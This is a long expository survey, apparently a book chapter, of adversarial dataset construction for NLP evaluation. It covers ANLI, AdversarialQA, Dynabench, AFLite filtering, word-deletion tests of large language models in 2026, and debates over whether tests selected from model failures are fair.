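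Newer work again finds clearer benefits for sentiment than for inference. In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had a language model edit an item until a separate classifier gave it a different label. After each failed edit, the language model received feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or the words that most affected its prediction. Training on edits by the open model OLMo2-7B raised accuracy on human-edited film reviews from 50.1% to between 71.1% and 90.9%, depending on the feedback. Training on human edits raised it to 91.3%.

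On SNLI pairs with human-edited premises, the same method lowered accuracy from 33.4% to between 27.0% and 33.0%, while human edits raised it to 50.9%. The baseline model got only 40.9% of ordinary SNLI pairs right, so the experiment is weak evidence about well-trained NLI models. The method also accepts an edit when the classifier changes its answer, whether or not a person would, and this weakness could matter more for inference. If the classifier relies on an artefact, an edit can be accepted just for changing the artefact, and training on that edit would reinforce that reliance.

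Results also differ between languages. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), training on model-written edits lowered accuracy on human-edited items in the English part of XNLI, a multilingual inference benchmark, but raised it noticeably in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. The same training generally helped on SIB200, a topic classification benchmark. Most of this evidence comes from classifiers much smaller than current language models. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that fine-tuning large language models on such edits has received limited attention so far.

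## Inference items written to fool the model: ANLI, 2019 to 2026

Near misses start from an existing item, but researchers can also have people write new items while a model answers them, and reward the writers when the model is wrong. This method, called adversarial data collection, produced the Adversarial NLI dataset (ANLI) in 2019. ANLI's writers saw the model's answer after every attempt. Gardner and colleagues later advised against showing model answers to people writing contrast sets.

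### Earlier contests between people and models

*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes a language version of Build It Break It Fix It, a computer security contest in which some teams write programs and others look for weaknesses in them. "Builders" submitted programs that judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive. "Breakers" looked at sample outputs and wrote minimal pairs, for instance by changing "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!" A pair broke a program if the program got exactly one of the two sentences right.

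Each of the six programs broke on 24% to 29% of the pairs. This measure is hard to interpret because a program that gets both sentences wrong does not count as broken. The program with the lowest average F1 score, 0.457, broke less often than one that scored 0.490. The breakers also supplied their own gold labels, and the organisers found some of these questionable. In one pair that all six programs failed, the breakers replaced "a little too willing" with "just willing enough" and changed the label from negative to positive, although both versions call the film bizarre and sometimes repulsive. Ettinger and colleagues recommended that outsiders check disputed labels in future contests.

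In *Mastering the Dungeon* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), crowdworkers competed to teach a virtual dragon to follow typed commands in a text adventure. In each of five rounds, 30 workers wrote commands and the matching actions. The researchers trained a separate model on each worker's examples, together with everyone's examples from earlier rounds, and scored it mainly on what the other workers had written. The workers with the best models earned a bonus. A model trained on all the data from the competition got 41.8% of test commands right, compared with 33.4% for a model trained on data collected at the same cost without competition.

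Part of the gain came from workers writing more examples to win. When everyone wrote ten examples, accuracy was 40.2%, and it fell to 38.6% if workers did not learn which commands the current model could already follow. The scoring also discouraged bizarre commands, because each worker's own model had to learn from them and then do well on other people's examples. ANLI's writers had no such reason to avoid bizarre examples, since they earned their bonus for fooling the model.

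Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, combined attacks on a model with retraining. Crowdworkers tried to write offensive messages that a BERT classifier would mark as safe, and could earn up to five points, with two tries for each. They averaged 4.56 points against the original classifier and 1.6 after two rounds of retraining. Their messages also became subtler. At most 2.6% contained profanity in any round, compared with 18.2% of offensive messages that people wrote with no classifier to fool. The successful writers used more negation and figurative language, and relied more on what readers know about the world.

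On the round 3 messages, the classifier that workers had just attacked scored an F1 of 0, while the older version it had replaced scored 32.1. Round 3 contained only messages that the newer classifier had missed, so its score had to be zero even though it was not worse than the older one. The same happens in ANLI.

### How the writers and the model took turns

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected ANLI in three rounds. Each round followed the same steps.

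1. A crowdworker received a context, which is a short passage that serves as the premise, and a target label, such as "contradiction".
2. The worker wrote a hypothesis that fitted the target label but might lead the model to choose another one.
3. The model answered, and the worker saw the probability it gave to each label. If the model chose the target label, the worker could try again, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds. If it chose another label, the worker explained why the model might have gone wrong.
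4. Two other people checked each item that had fooled the model. If only one of them agreed with the writer, a third person decided. If the checkers agreed on a different label, their label replaced the writer's. The researchers discarded items on which nobody agreed.
5. The researchers built the test set only from items that had fooled the model and whose label the checkers had confirmed. The training set also included items that the model had answered correctly, which nobody had checked.
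6. They trained a new model on the new items and older data, and the next round began with that model.

MNLI's writers had also been given a label to write for, but no model answered their items. The ANLI researchers used some writers only for the test sets, so that a model could not learn those writers' habits from the training data.

In rounds 2 and 3, the workers tried to fool several RoBERTa models that differed only in their random seed. The program picked one for each turn, so workers could not tailor their hypotheses to the quirks of a single model. FEVER, in the table below, is a dataset of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia.

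| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to fool | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Its NLI training data | SNLI and MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and round 1 | the same, plus round 2 |
| Source of contexts | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and instructions |
| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Model disagreed with the writer | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
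| Checkers confirmed the model's error | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average number of tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The three training sets contain 162,865 items. The confirmed error rate more than halved after round 1, but the researchers had changed both the model's design and its training data, so the drop does not show how much the new items helped. Rounds 2 and 3 are easier to compare because both used RoBERTa. Between them, the error rate on Wikipedia contexts fell from 8.1% to 6.9%. The average number of tries is a less reliable sign of difficulty because the limit rose from five to ten after round 1.

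In round 1, the checkers confirmed about 62% of the model's apparent errors (18.3 out of 29.7). In rounds 2 and 3, they confirmed only about half. As a model improves, it makes fewer real mistakes, but people still write some items with wrong or debatable labels. Those items then make up a larger share of the apparent errors, so a test without independent checks becomes less reliable.

Some items that passed the checks are still doubtful. In one, a man gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is that he gave "some" of it. The gold label is "contradiction", because people usually take "some" to mean "not all", although in logic "all" entails "some". Another passage describes a 2004 film as a remake of a 1978 film of the same name. The hypothesis, "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old", is labeled as entailed, but readers can work that out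 only if they know it was written in 2019. A linguist who reviewed 500 items from each round flagged 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable, so doubtful items don't explain most of the errors on ANLI.

### Faults of one model and faults that models share

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the three test sets. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

| Model and its NLI training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
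|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI, MNLI (the model to fool in round 1) | 0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa: SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa: SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 (to fool in round 2) | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa: the same, plus round 2 (to fool in round 3) | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |
| BERT: SNLI, MNLI, rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |

BERT scores 0 on round 1 because the round consists of items that fooled it. RoBERTa, trained for NLI on the same two datasets, got 47.6% of these items right, so nearly half exposed a fault that BERT had and RoBERTa did not. Both models failed on the other 52.4%. RoBERTa gets 90.8% of ordinary MNLI items right, so items that fool BERT are much harder for RoBERTa too, although ANLI's longer premises may explain part of the difference.

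In round 2, each item had to fool only whichever RoBERTa network the program had picked, so a score of zero was not guaranteed. If the errors had come from chance differences between training runs, the other networks would have got most of the items right. The reported score was 19.3%, far below what guessing would give, so the workers had found weaknesses that RoBERTa networks trained in this way share.

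Round 3 also exposes some weaknesses in RoBERTa that BERT does not share. After training on rounds 1 and 2, BERT scored 33.4% on round 3, compared with 20.4% for the RoBERTa model that the workers had attacked, although RoBERTa does better on SNLI and MNLI. But BERT did no better than guessing, so most of the items were hard for it too. A ranking of models on such a test therefore depends partly on which model the writers were trying to fool.

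### What the hypotheses give away

Nie and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone, as Gururangan and Poliak had done with simpler models on SNLI and MNLI. The table compares these models with ones trained on both premises and hypotheses.

| Training data | Input | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MNLI | both sentences | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
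| SNLI, MNLI | hypothesis only | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | both sentences | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |
| SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | hypothesis only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 71.4 | 60.2 |

A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI scores at or below chance on ANLI, so the artefacts it learned from those datasets do not help there. This is expected, because ANLI's items were written to fool a model, and a hypothesis containing a familiar cue for its correct label would seldom have done so. But a hypothesis-only model trained on ANLI scores 43% to 50%, so ANLI's hypotheses also reveal something about their labels. They may contain new artefacts, or the model may have learned facts about the people and places they mention.

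Including the premise raises the score by only 2.6 points in round 2 and 1.6 points in round 3. This small difference does not prove that the full model makes no use of the premise, because the full model and the hypothesis-only model may get different items right. Nie and colleagues considered whether ANLI's training items might be poor. They trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone, and it scored 86.3% on MNLI, about as well as BERT trained on the much larger SNLI and MNLI collections. They concluded that the training data are good and that the test sets are so difficult that the models could not do better than a guess based on the hypothesis.

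The scores suggest that models learned something about the style of the writers whose items they trained on, although Nie and colleagues call the difference on items by the reserved writers negligible. RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 31.4% on the reserved writers' items and 31.1% on the whole ANLI test set, so these items were no harder than the rest. After training on ANLI as well, it scored 49.7% on the reserved writers' items and 53.7% on the whole set. BERT and XLNet showed gaps of 5.1 and 3.1 points after the same training. These gaps are small next to the gain from training on ANLI, which was more than 18 points for RoBERTa even on the reserved writers' items.

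### Did training on ANLI help on other tests?

Adding ANLI to the training data hardly changed RoBERTa's scores on SNLI and MNLI. To test whether the gains on ANLI came only from having more data, the researchers replaced part of the SNLI and MNLI training data with the same number of ANLI items. Accuracy on ANLI's development sets rose from 45.1% to 72.6% in round 1, from 26.1% to 42.9% in round 2 and from 27.1% to 42.0% in round 3. Accuracy elsewhere barely changed, going from 92.5% to 92.3% on SNLI and from 89.8% to 90.3% on MNLI. The model therefore learned something from the ANLI items that it would not have learned from more SNLI and MNLI items.

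The researchers also used "stress tests", sets of NLI items that a program had built around particular difficulties. The table compares RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER with RoBERTa trained on those three datasets plus ANLI. For tests with two parts, it gives the score for the part drawn from the same genres as MNLI's training data.

| Test | Without ANLI | With ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1 | 80.6 |
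| Antonyms | 81.6 | 85.9 |
| Negation | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| Word overlap | 67.9 | 67.4 |
| Hard SNLI items | 84.5 | 84.7 |

Nie and colleagues write that ANLI appears particularly useful for the first four of these tests. The scores support this for numerical reasoning and antonyms, but ANLI made almost no difference for negation and word overlap. The gain in numerical reasoning fits what the workers wrote. Wikipedia articles often begin with dates, and 38% of the round 1 items the linguist examined involved numbers or quantities. The benefit seems to depend on which weaknesses the workers exploited, much as edits that reverse a label help most with the kinds of change the editors made.

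### Deleting words from both sentences

If a model needs the meaning of both sentences to answer, deleting important words should lower its score to near chance. *NLI Data Sanity Check* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2021) removed whole word classes, such as nouns or verbs, from MNLI and ANLI. Without nouns, one neutral MNLI pair has the premise "The had been found in a in the" and the hypothesis "The that was in the was powdered". BERT, trained on complete sentences, still labelled the pair correctly.

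BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell only from 83.7% to 69.8% when nouns were removed from the test sentences, and to 74.0% when verbs were removed. It fell to 52.9% when only nouns and verbs were left. A BERT model both trained and tested on sentences without nouns scored 73.4%.

Deleting the nouns sometimes leaves enough information for a reader to label the item. In another item, the premise becomes "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a". A person could reasonably answer "contradiction", the gold label. Talman and colleagues did not measure how well people do on the altered items, so some of BERT's correct answers may come from sound reasoning about the remaining words.

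On ANLI, RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 43.7% in round 1, from 48.9% to 36.0% in round 2 and from 44.4% to 32.4% in round 3. Shuffling the words of each sentence lowered accuracy to 35.5%, 33.8% and 36.0% in the three rounds, so word order mattered a great deal. By contrast, several studies from 2021 had found that models often gave the same answers to SNLI, MNLI and similar items after such shuffling.

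Talman and colleagues conclude that ANLI is a better benchmark than MNLI because the deletions harm performance on it more. The loss in points is a misleading measure of that harm. The model lost a similar number of points on round 3 of ANLI (12.0) and on MNLI (13.9), but its round 3 score was only 11 points above chance before the deletions, so they reduced it to about chance.

A 2022 study by the same group extended the deletions to the other tasks in GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes MNLI. The results varied widely by task. Deleting nouns lowered RoBERTa's score for recognising paraphrases from 88.7 to 82.3, and its score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical from 64.0 to 17.8. The grammar result is unsurprising, since deleting the nouns makes most sentences ungrammatical.

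### Retained performance in 2026

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated the deletions with eight large language models. To compare models that start from different scores, they calculate the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

*R* = 100 · (*s*_pert − *c*) / (*s*_clean − *c*).

Here *s*_clean is the accuracy on ordinary items, *s*_pert the accuracy on altered ones and *c* the accuracy expected from guessing. *R* is 100 if the change does no harm and 0 if the model falls to chance. The base version of RoBERTa scored 87.8% on ordinary MNLI items and 72.8% without nouns. With three labels, *c* is 33.3%, so

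*R* = 100 · (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) = 100 · 39.5 / 54.5 ≈ 72.

Raw accuracy can underestimate what a model retains. When nouns were removed, Meta's Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to at least 96% of the items in three of the tests. Such a model may still give "contradiction" a higher score for true contradictions than for other items, but not by enough to change its answer. Where a model's answer scores were available, the researchers therefore subtracted each answer's average score over all items before picking the highest. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro on MNLI, this correction raised *R* from 22 to 49.

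The table gives accuracy on ordinary items and *R* without nouns. The ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds.

| System | MNLI accuracy | MNLI *R* | ANLI accuracy | ANLI *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
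| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

On altered items, systems that answer directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance for MNLI and 14% to 29% for ANLI. Size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show. Only Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI, answering about half of the altered items correctly on both. Its scores come from 400 items per task and are not corrected for a tendency to prefer one answer, so they are weak evidence that reasoning models in general behave differently.

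### Shortcuts or memorised items?

A large language model could do well on a damaged MNLI item because it saw the original during training and recognises what is left. MNLI is older than ANLI and widely copied, so such contamination might explain the difference between the two datasets. The other explanation is that the damaged items still contain artefacts.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training text of OLMo's previous version for runs of 13 words from the benchmarks. They found 72% of ANLI's round 1 premises and 21% of MNLI's, probably because ANLI took its premises from Wikipedia. Long hypotheses from either benchmark rarely appeared. The four models with public weights did not lose less on items whose premises were in this text. In seven of 80 comparisons, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. These seven differences went in both directions, and about four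 would be expected by chance.

To look for shortcuts, the researchers used a hypothesis-only classifier to divide the MNLI items into easy and hard ones, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. For Qwen and the two OLMo models, removing the nouns lowered scores on the easy items by 2.0 to 7.5 points less than on the hard ones. For GPT-4o, it lowered scores on the easy items by 9.2 points more, and the other commercial models showed no reliable difference. The evidence for shortcuts on MNLI is therefore mixed, and the researchers accept that they cannot rule out memorisation for the commercial models.

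The researchers therefore had new items written that no model could have seen. The premises came from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not part of the comparison wrote hypotheses in two styles. For the MNLI style, they followed MNLI's instructions and examples. For the cue-free style, they had to avoid the best-known artefacts, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without knowing the intended labels, and the researchers kept 168 items in the MNLI style and 148 in the cue-free style. Another 52 pairs, made from earlier and later versions of Wikipedia sentences, bring the total to 368.

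If the models had relied on memorised items, they should have lost their advantage on the new MNLI-style items. If they had relied on artefacts, they should have kept that advantage but done worse on the cue-free items. The table gives the range of *R* across the models.

| Words left in the item | MNLI style | Cue-free |
|---|---|---|
| All except nouns (eight models) | 50 to 75 | 37 to 57 |
| Only nouns and verbs (seven models) | 42 to 59 | 62 to 74 |

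With nouns removed, every model retained more of its performance on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free items, and roughly as much as it had on MNLI. This is good evidence that the MNLI results can be explained without memorised items. With only nouns and verbs left, every model tested retained more of its performance on the cue-free items.

The researchers attribute the reversal to function words such as "not", "no" and "never". Deleting the nouns leaves these words in place, so a model can still use them to guess "contradiction". Keeping only nouns and verbs removes them, so MNLI-style items lose their cues. In the new items, 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions contained a negation, and none of the cue-free contradictions did.

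But a model that reads correctly would also show part of this reversal. Keeping only the nouns and verbs turns both sentences of the earlier pair, "The museum is open on Mondays" and "The museum is not open on Mondays", into "museum is Mondays", so no reader could tell that they had contradicted each other. Removing only the nouns leaves "The is open on" and "The is not open on", from which a careful reader could still infer a contradiction.

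Removing the whole premise avoids this difficulty, because the model then has nothing to compare with the hypothesis. Without the premise, the six models with corrected scores retained 17% to 39% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, so some answers can be guessed from the hypothesis alone. But they retained a similar share on ANLI, 15% to 37%, and three of the six retained more there than on MNLI. Clues in the hypothesis therefore cannot fully explain why deleting nouns lowers performance so much more on ANLI. ANLI items may also depend more on names, dates and other details that nouns carry.

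A model may also answer a damaged item from general knowledge. The researchers tested this with BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with supporting passages. Its yes-or-no questions had no obvious wording cues, yet five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without seeing the passages. A high *R* therefore does not prove that a model used shortcuts or memorised items.

The size of the differences between the two styles is also uncertain. With so few items, a gap of less than about 16 points in *R* for a single model could be due to chance, by a rough calculation from the published figures. Without nouns, only Qwen and the two OLMo models show a larger gap. All eight models answered the same items, so their agreement is not eight independent confirmations. The researchers caution that a single volunteer labelled most of the items, that none of the volunteers was a native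 English speaker, and that the cue-free hypotheses differ in other ways, such as being longer. Their search for copied text would miss paraphrases, and they tried only one form of prompt for each task.

### Scores on ANLI in 2026

ANLI is still difficult for many models. On the unaltered items, Grok 4.7 averaged 77.9% over the three rounds and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 75.2%. OLMo 3 7B averaged 51.4%, lower than the RoBERTa model from 2019, but RoBERTa had trained on ANLI, while the newer models received only an instruction. The comparison leaves out the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the best current score may be higher.

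The same eight language models got 93% to 98% of the new cue-free items right when no words were missing. They can therefore draw ordinary inferences without the best-known cues, so their errors on ANLI must come largely from what makes its items unusual. That could be longer passages, harder reasoning or labels that people would dispute.

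## Question writing against a model, and whether the resulting tests are fair

ANLI cannot show how a model's strength alone affects what people write against it, because its models also differed in training data. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) kept the training data fixed by training three models of increasing strength, all on SQuAD, the reading-comprehension dataset that Jia and Liang had tested with distractors. Crowdworkers then wrote questions against each model, producing the 36,000 questions known as AdversarialQA.

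### Three models to beat

A worker read a passage from Wikipedia, wrote a question about it and highlighted the answer. The model then answered the question, and a program compared the two answers by F1, the measure of shared words used for SQuAD. An F1 above 40% counted as a win for the model, so the model would win with "New York City" if the worker had highlighted "New York". If the score was lower, the worker won and the question went into the dataset. Workers kept trying until they won, and earned $2 for a batch of up to five winning questions.

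The weakest model the questions were written against was BiDAF, one of the systems Jia and Liang had used to develop their distractors. The others were the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa.

| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions | 77.5 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Questions that beat the model | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Questions that other people could answer | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
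| People's F1 on the test questions | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |
| F1 of retrained copies of the model on the test questions | 21.3 | 29.4 | 26.7 |

The questions that beat stronger models were also harder for people, so part of the added difficulty is not specific to machines. A question counted as answerable if at least one of three other people gave an answer matching the writer's, which is lenient because the other two could disagree. The researchers removed unanswerable questions from the validation and test sets but did not check the training questions this way.

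Writers also borrowed less of the passage's wording. The longest run of words that a question shares with its passage averages 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.0 in the questions written against RoBERTa, so a system that matches words gets less help from these questions than from SQuAD's. More of the questions required background knowledge, comparisons or several steps of inference.

The last row of the table comes from ten new copies of each model, trained on the same data with different random seeds. The models that the workers faced got none of these questions exactly right, but the copies got between 12% and 19% exactly right. Some questions must therefore depend on accidents of one training run. A new model that gets 15% of them exactly right may be no better than the one the workers were trying to fool.

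### Dynabench

AdversarialQA became the first question-answering round on Dynabench, an open-source platform that Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) proposed as an alternative to fixed benchmarks. The platform extends ANLI's cycle of writing, checking and retraining to other tasks, with the best current models as opponents. Writers work in a web browser, where they can also see which words most affected the model's answer.

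The platform started with four tasks. The last column gives the share of all items on which other people confirmed that the model made an error.

| Task | Rounds | Items | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

Kiela and colleagues read these rates as a clear sign that language processing was "far from solved". The rates show that people could still find many errors, but they depend on how skilled and determined the writers were, and they do not measure how often a model goes wrong on ordinary text. The researchers also point out that the rates are not comparable between tasks, because the models and interfaces differed.

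Trained analysts in the hate speech project also wrote near misses for about half of the items in its last three rounds. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests. That score is better evidence of progress than a falling error rate on the project's own items.

In a sentiment study, some workers edited a sentence from a real review until it fooled the model, and others wrote from scratch. The edited sentences were more varied, so starting from real text seems to help writers avoid relying on a few tricks.

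Other researchers soon used the platform. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) built a 20-round experiment on its code, and a 2022 workshop used the platform for a competition. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe taking part in the competition. They had postgraduate training in linguistics and language processing, and wrote 100 questions against the leading question-answering model of the time.

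Dynabench counted 47 of the writers' questions as wins. The writers attributed two of these to their own mistakes, but found ten other questions where the platform had marked a wrong answer right, usually because of its 40% F1 threshold. Asked what Eric Fellner was working on, the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". The correct answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". The model's answer has four of the seven words and nothing else, so its F1 is 8/11, or 73%.

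Some of their tactics exploited the model's habits more than they tested its reading. For example, they asked for the "full location" of a story because the model tended to give short answers. They also report that many of their successful questions were unnatural. Someone working alone needed about 26 minutes for each successful question, whereas the crowdworkers in 2020 spent under 12 minutes on a batch of up to five questions against RoBERTa. The writers and the models were different, so this comparison is only a rough sign that writing successful questions now takes longer.

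### Filtering a finished collection

In adversarial filtering, a program can go through a finished collection and keep only the items that are hard for a model, without a writer and a model having to interact. Zellers and colleagues used filtering to build SWAG in 2018 and HellaSwag in 2019, as Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) recount in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Both are multiple-choice tests of common sense whose wrong options came from text-generating models. HellaSwag used stronger models for the filtering. A stronger filter can catch more of the artefacts that such generators leave behind, but artefacts it cannot detect will remain.

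AFLite, a filtering algorithm introduced with WinoGrande, works in rounds.

1. A pretrained model such as BERT, given some training on the task, turns each item into a list of numbers.
2. The program splits the remaining items at random many times. For each split, it trains a simple classifier on the numbers from one part and predicts the labels in the other.
3. Each item *i* gets a predictability score, *p*(*i*) = (correct predictions for *i*) / (all predictions for *i*).
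4. The program removes the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as they reach a threshold *τ*.
5. It starts another round with what is left, and stops when it has reached the target size or can no longer find enough easy items.

Suppose 45 of 50 classifiers predict an item's label correctly. The item's score is 0.9, so AFLite would remove it with a threshold of 0.75. The score doesn't show why the item was easy. AFLite would remove it whether the classifiers used an artefact such as the word "not" or the pretrained model's numbers captured the sentences' meaning well enough to indicate the right answer.

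### Different without being better

Bowman and Dahl object to selecting test items by a model's failures, whether a program or a person supplies the candidates. They accept that ordinary benchmarks contain too many easy and repetitive items, but they argue that a test made of failures can leave out skills that the task requires and the model already has. If the model handles negation well, for instance, few items with negation will remain, and a later model that handles negation badly will score only slightly lower as a result.

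They also argue that such tests reward models for being "different without being better". In an invented example, model A answers 100 of 1,000 candidate items wrongly, and these 100 become the test. Model B also makes 100 errors on the 1,000 items, but only 20 are on items that A got wrong. Model C makes just 50 errors, all on items that A got wrong. B therefore scores 80% on the test and C scores 50%, although C makes half as many errors across all 1,000 items.

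| Model | Score on all 1,000 items | Errors on the 100 kept items | Score on the kept items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the adversary) | 90% | 100 | 0% |
| B | 90% | 20 | 80% |
| C | 95% | 50 | 50% |

On the filtered test, B beats C by 30 points even though it makes twice as many errors overall. Most of B's errors are on items the filter removed. Bowman and Dahl point out that researchers could exploit this, for example by pretraining a model on text the adversary never saw so that the two make different mistakes.

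They would rather improve fixed, ordinary test sets by designing better items, checking labels more thoroughly and collecting more items. This becomes expensive as models improve. Raising accuracy from 98% to 98.1% removes 5% of the errors, just as raising it from 80% to 81% does, but detecting the smaller increase takes about a hundred times as many items. Filtering is attractive because researchers don't have to pay for all those easy items.

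Bowman and Dahl do see a use for occasional contests in which people try to fool several systems and the organisers compare how hard each one is to fool. Every system faces its own attackers, so none is at a disadvantage merely because it was the one used to select the test.

### Eighteen adversaries

Phang and colleagues measured how much the choice of adversary matters. They applied AFLite to the validation sets of SNLI, MNLI and two multiple-choice commonsense benchmarks, using each of 18 pretrained models as the adversary. They then tested fully trained versions of all 18 models on every filtered set. Their version of AFLite trained its classifiers only on training items, so the test items did not influence the classifiers used to filter them.

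Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for almost every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI validation set. On the examples left after filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, compared with about a third for always giving the same answer. The two common-sense benchmarks remained easier, perhaps because the models had performed less well on them to begin with, so the filter could remove less.

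The ranking of the models also changed from one adversary to the next, especially on SNLI and MNLI. Phang and colleagues suggest that this could be partly noise, since all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45% after filtering with strong adversaries. Neighbouring scores are then only 0.6 points apart on average. If a filtered set had 1,000 items, the standard error of a single score near 40% would be about 1.5 points, so chance alone could reorder many models.

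When the filter and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model almost always fell in the ranking, typically by several places out of 18, and it never rose. Noise does not explain this pattern. Only the weakest models avoided a large fall, because they had little or no room below them. The tested models had been trained separately from the versions used in the filter, so the penalty extends to other models built from the same pretrained model.

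Datasets that people wrote against a model gave similar but weaker evidence. On ANLI's second and third rounds, most models scored at about chance, while RoBERTa, the adversary the writers had tried to fool, scored clearly below chance. AdversarialQA was hard for all models and seemed slightly harder for its adversary. Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from these datasets, because only two of the 18 models they tested had been adversaries in them. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary's score to measure a dataset's difficulty.

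### How selection collects wrong labels

A model can also be marked wrong for giving the right answer when the gold label is wrong. Phang and colleagues looked for signs of this in SNLI and MNLI, where five people had labelled each validation item. The stronger the adversary, the less these people had agreed about the items that survived the filter. Such items may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the agreement rates don't show which.

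The following calculation is this text's own. Suppose that 3% of 1,000 candidate items are mislabelled, and that a model fails all of these and 10% of the sound ones. It fails 30 mislabelled items and 97 sound ones. A test built from its failures has 127 items, of which 30/127, or 24%, have the wrong label. In general, if a share *e* of the candidates is mislabelled and the model fails a share *q* of the sound ones, the share of wrong labels in the test is

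*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*q*).

The problem gets worse as models improve, as ANLI's later rounds suggested. If a better model fails only 2% of the sound items, the test keeps about 19 of them along with the 30 mislabelled ones, so 61% of its items are mislabelled.

Having other people check the items reduces this share. Suppose the checkers catch 80% of the mislabelled items and reject 10% of the sound ones. With the weaker model, about 6 mislabelled and 87 sound items remain, so 6% of the labels are wrong. With the better model, the same checking leaves 26% wrong. Checking therefore has to improve as the model improves, even if the writers are as careful as before.

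Stricter checking also removes valid items on which people disagree. Bartolo and colleagues accept that their answerability rule discards some valid questions. In the 20-round experiment, Wallace and colleagues kept an item only if three out of three people, or four out of five, agreed on its label. This rule removed 30% of the items that people wrote without a model and 37% of those written against a model that improved every round. A strict rule may therefore remove more of the difficult items that the method was meant to collect.

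### The reply from Dynabench

Kiela and colleagues answer several objections of this kind, without naming Bowman and Dahl. They accept that writing to fool a model can produce unnatural text, and recommend combining adversarial items with ordinary ones, preferably from natural sources. They say models should also be tested on every earlier round and on any good fixed test set, because discarding old tests when new ones exist would be a bad idea, as it would be in software development.

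Keeping the ordinary items in the evaluation is a good answer to the worry about lost skills, because a model that has trouble with negation will still lose points on them. But if the ordinary items are needed, adversarial items are not a sufficient benchmark by themselves.

Kiela and colleagues propose having people write test items against several models with different designs, so that the test is not tied too closely to one model. They add that results on ANLI did not differ dramatically between models, so this dependence might not yet be a serious problem. However, BERT did better on ANLI's third round than the RoBERTa model the writers were trying to fool, which gives some reason for doubt. Phang and colleagues agree that using several models might reduce the unfairness, but they expect it to cost more and not to resolve disputed labels.

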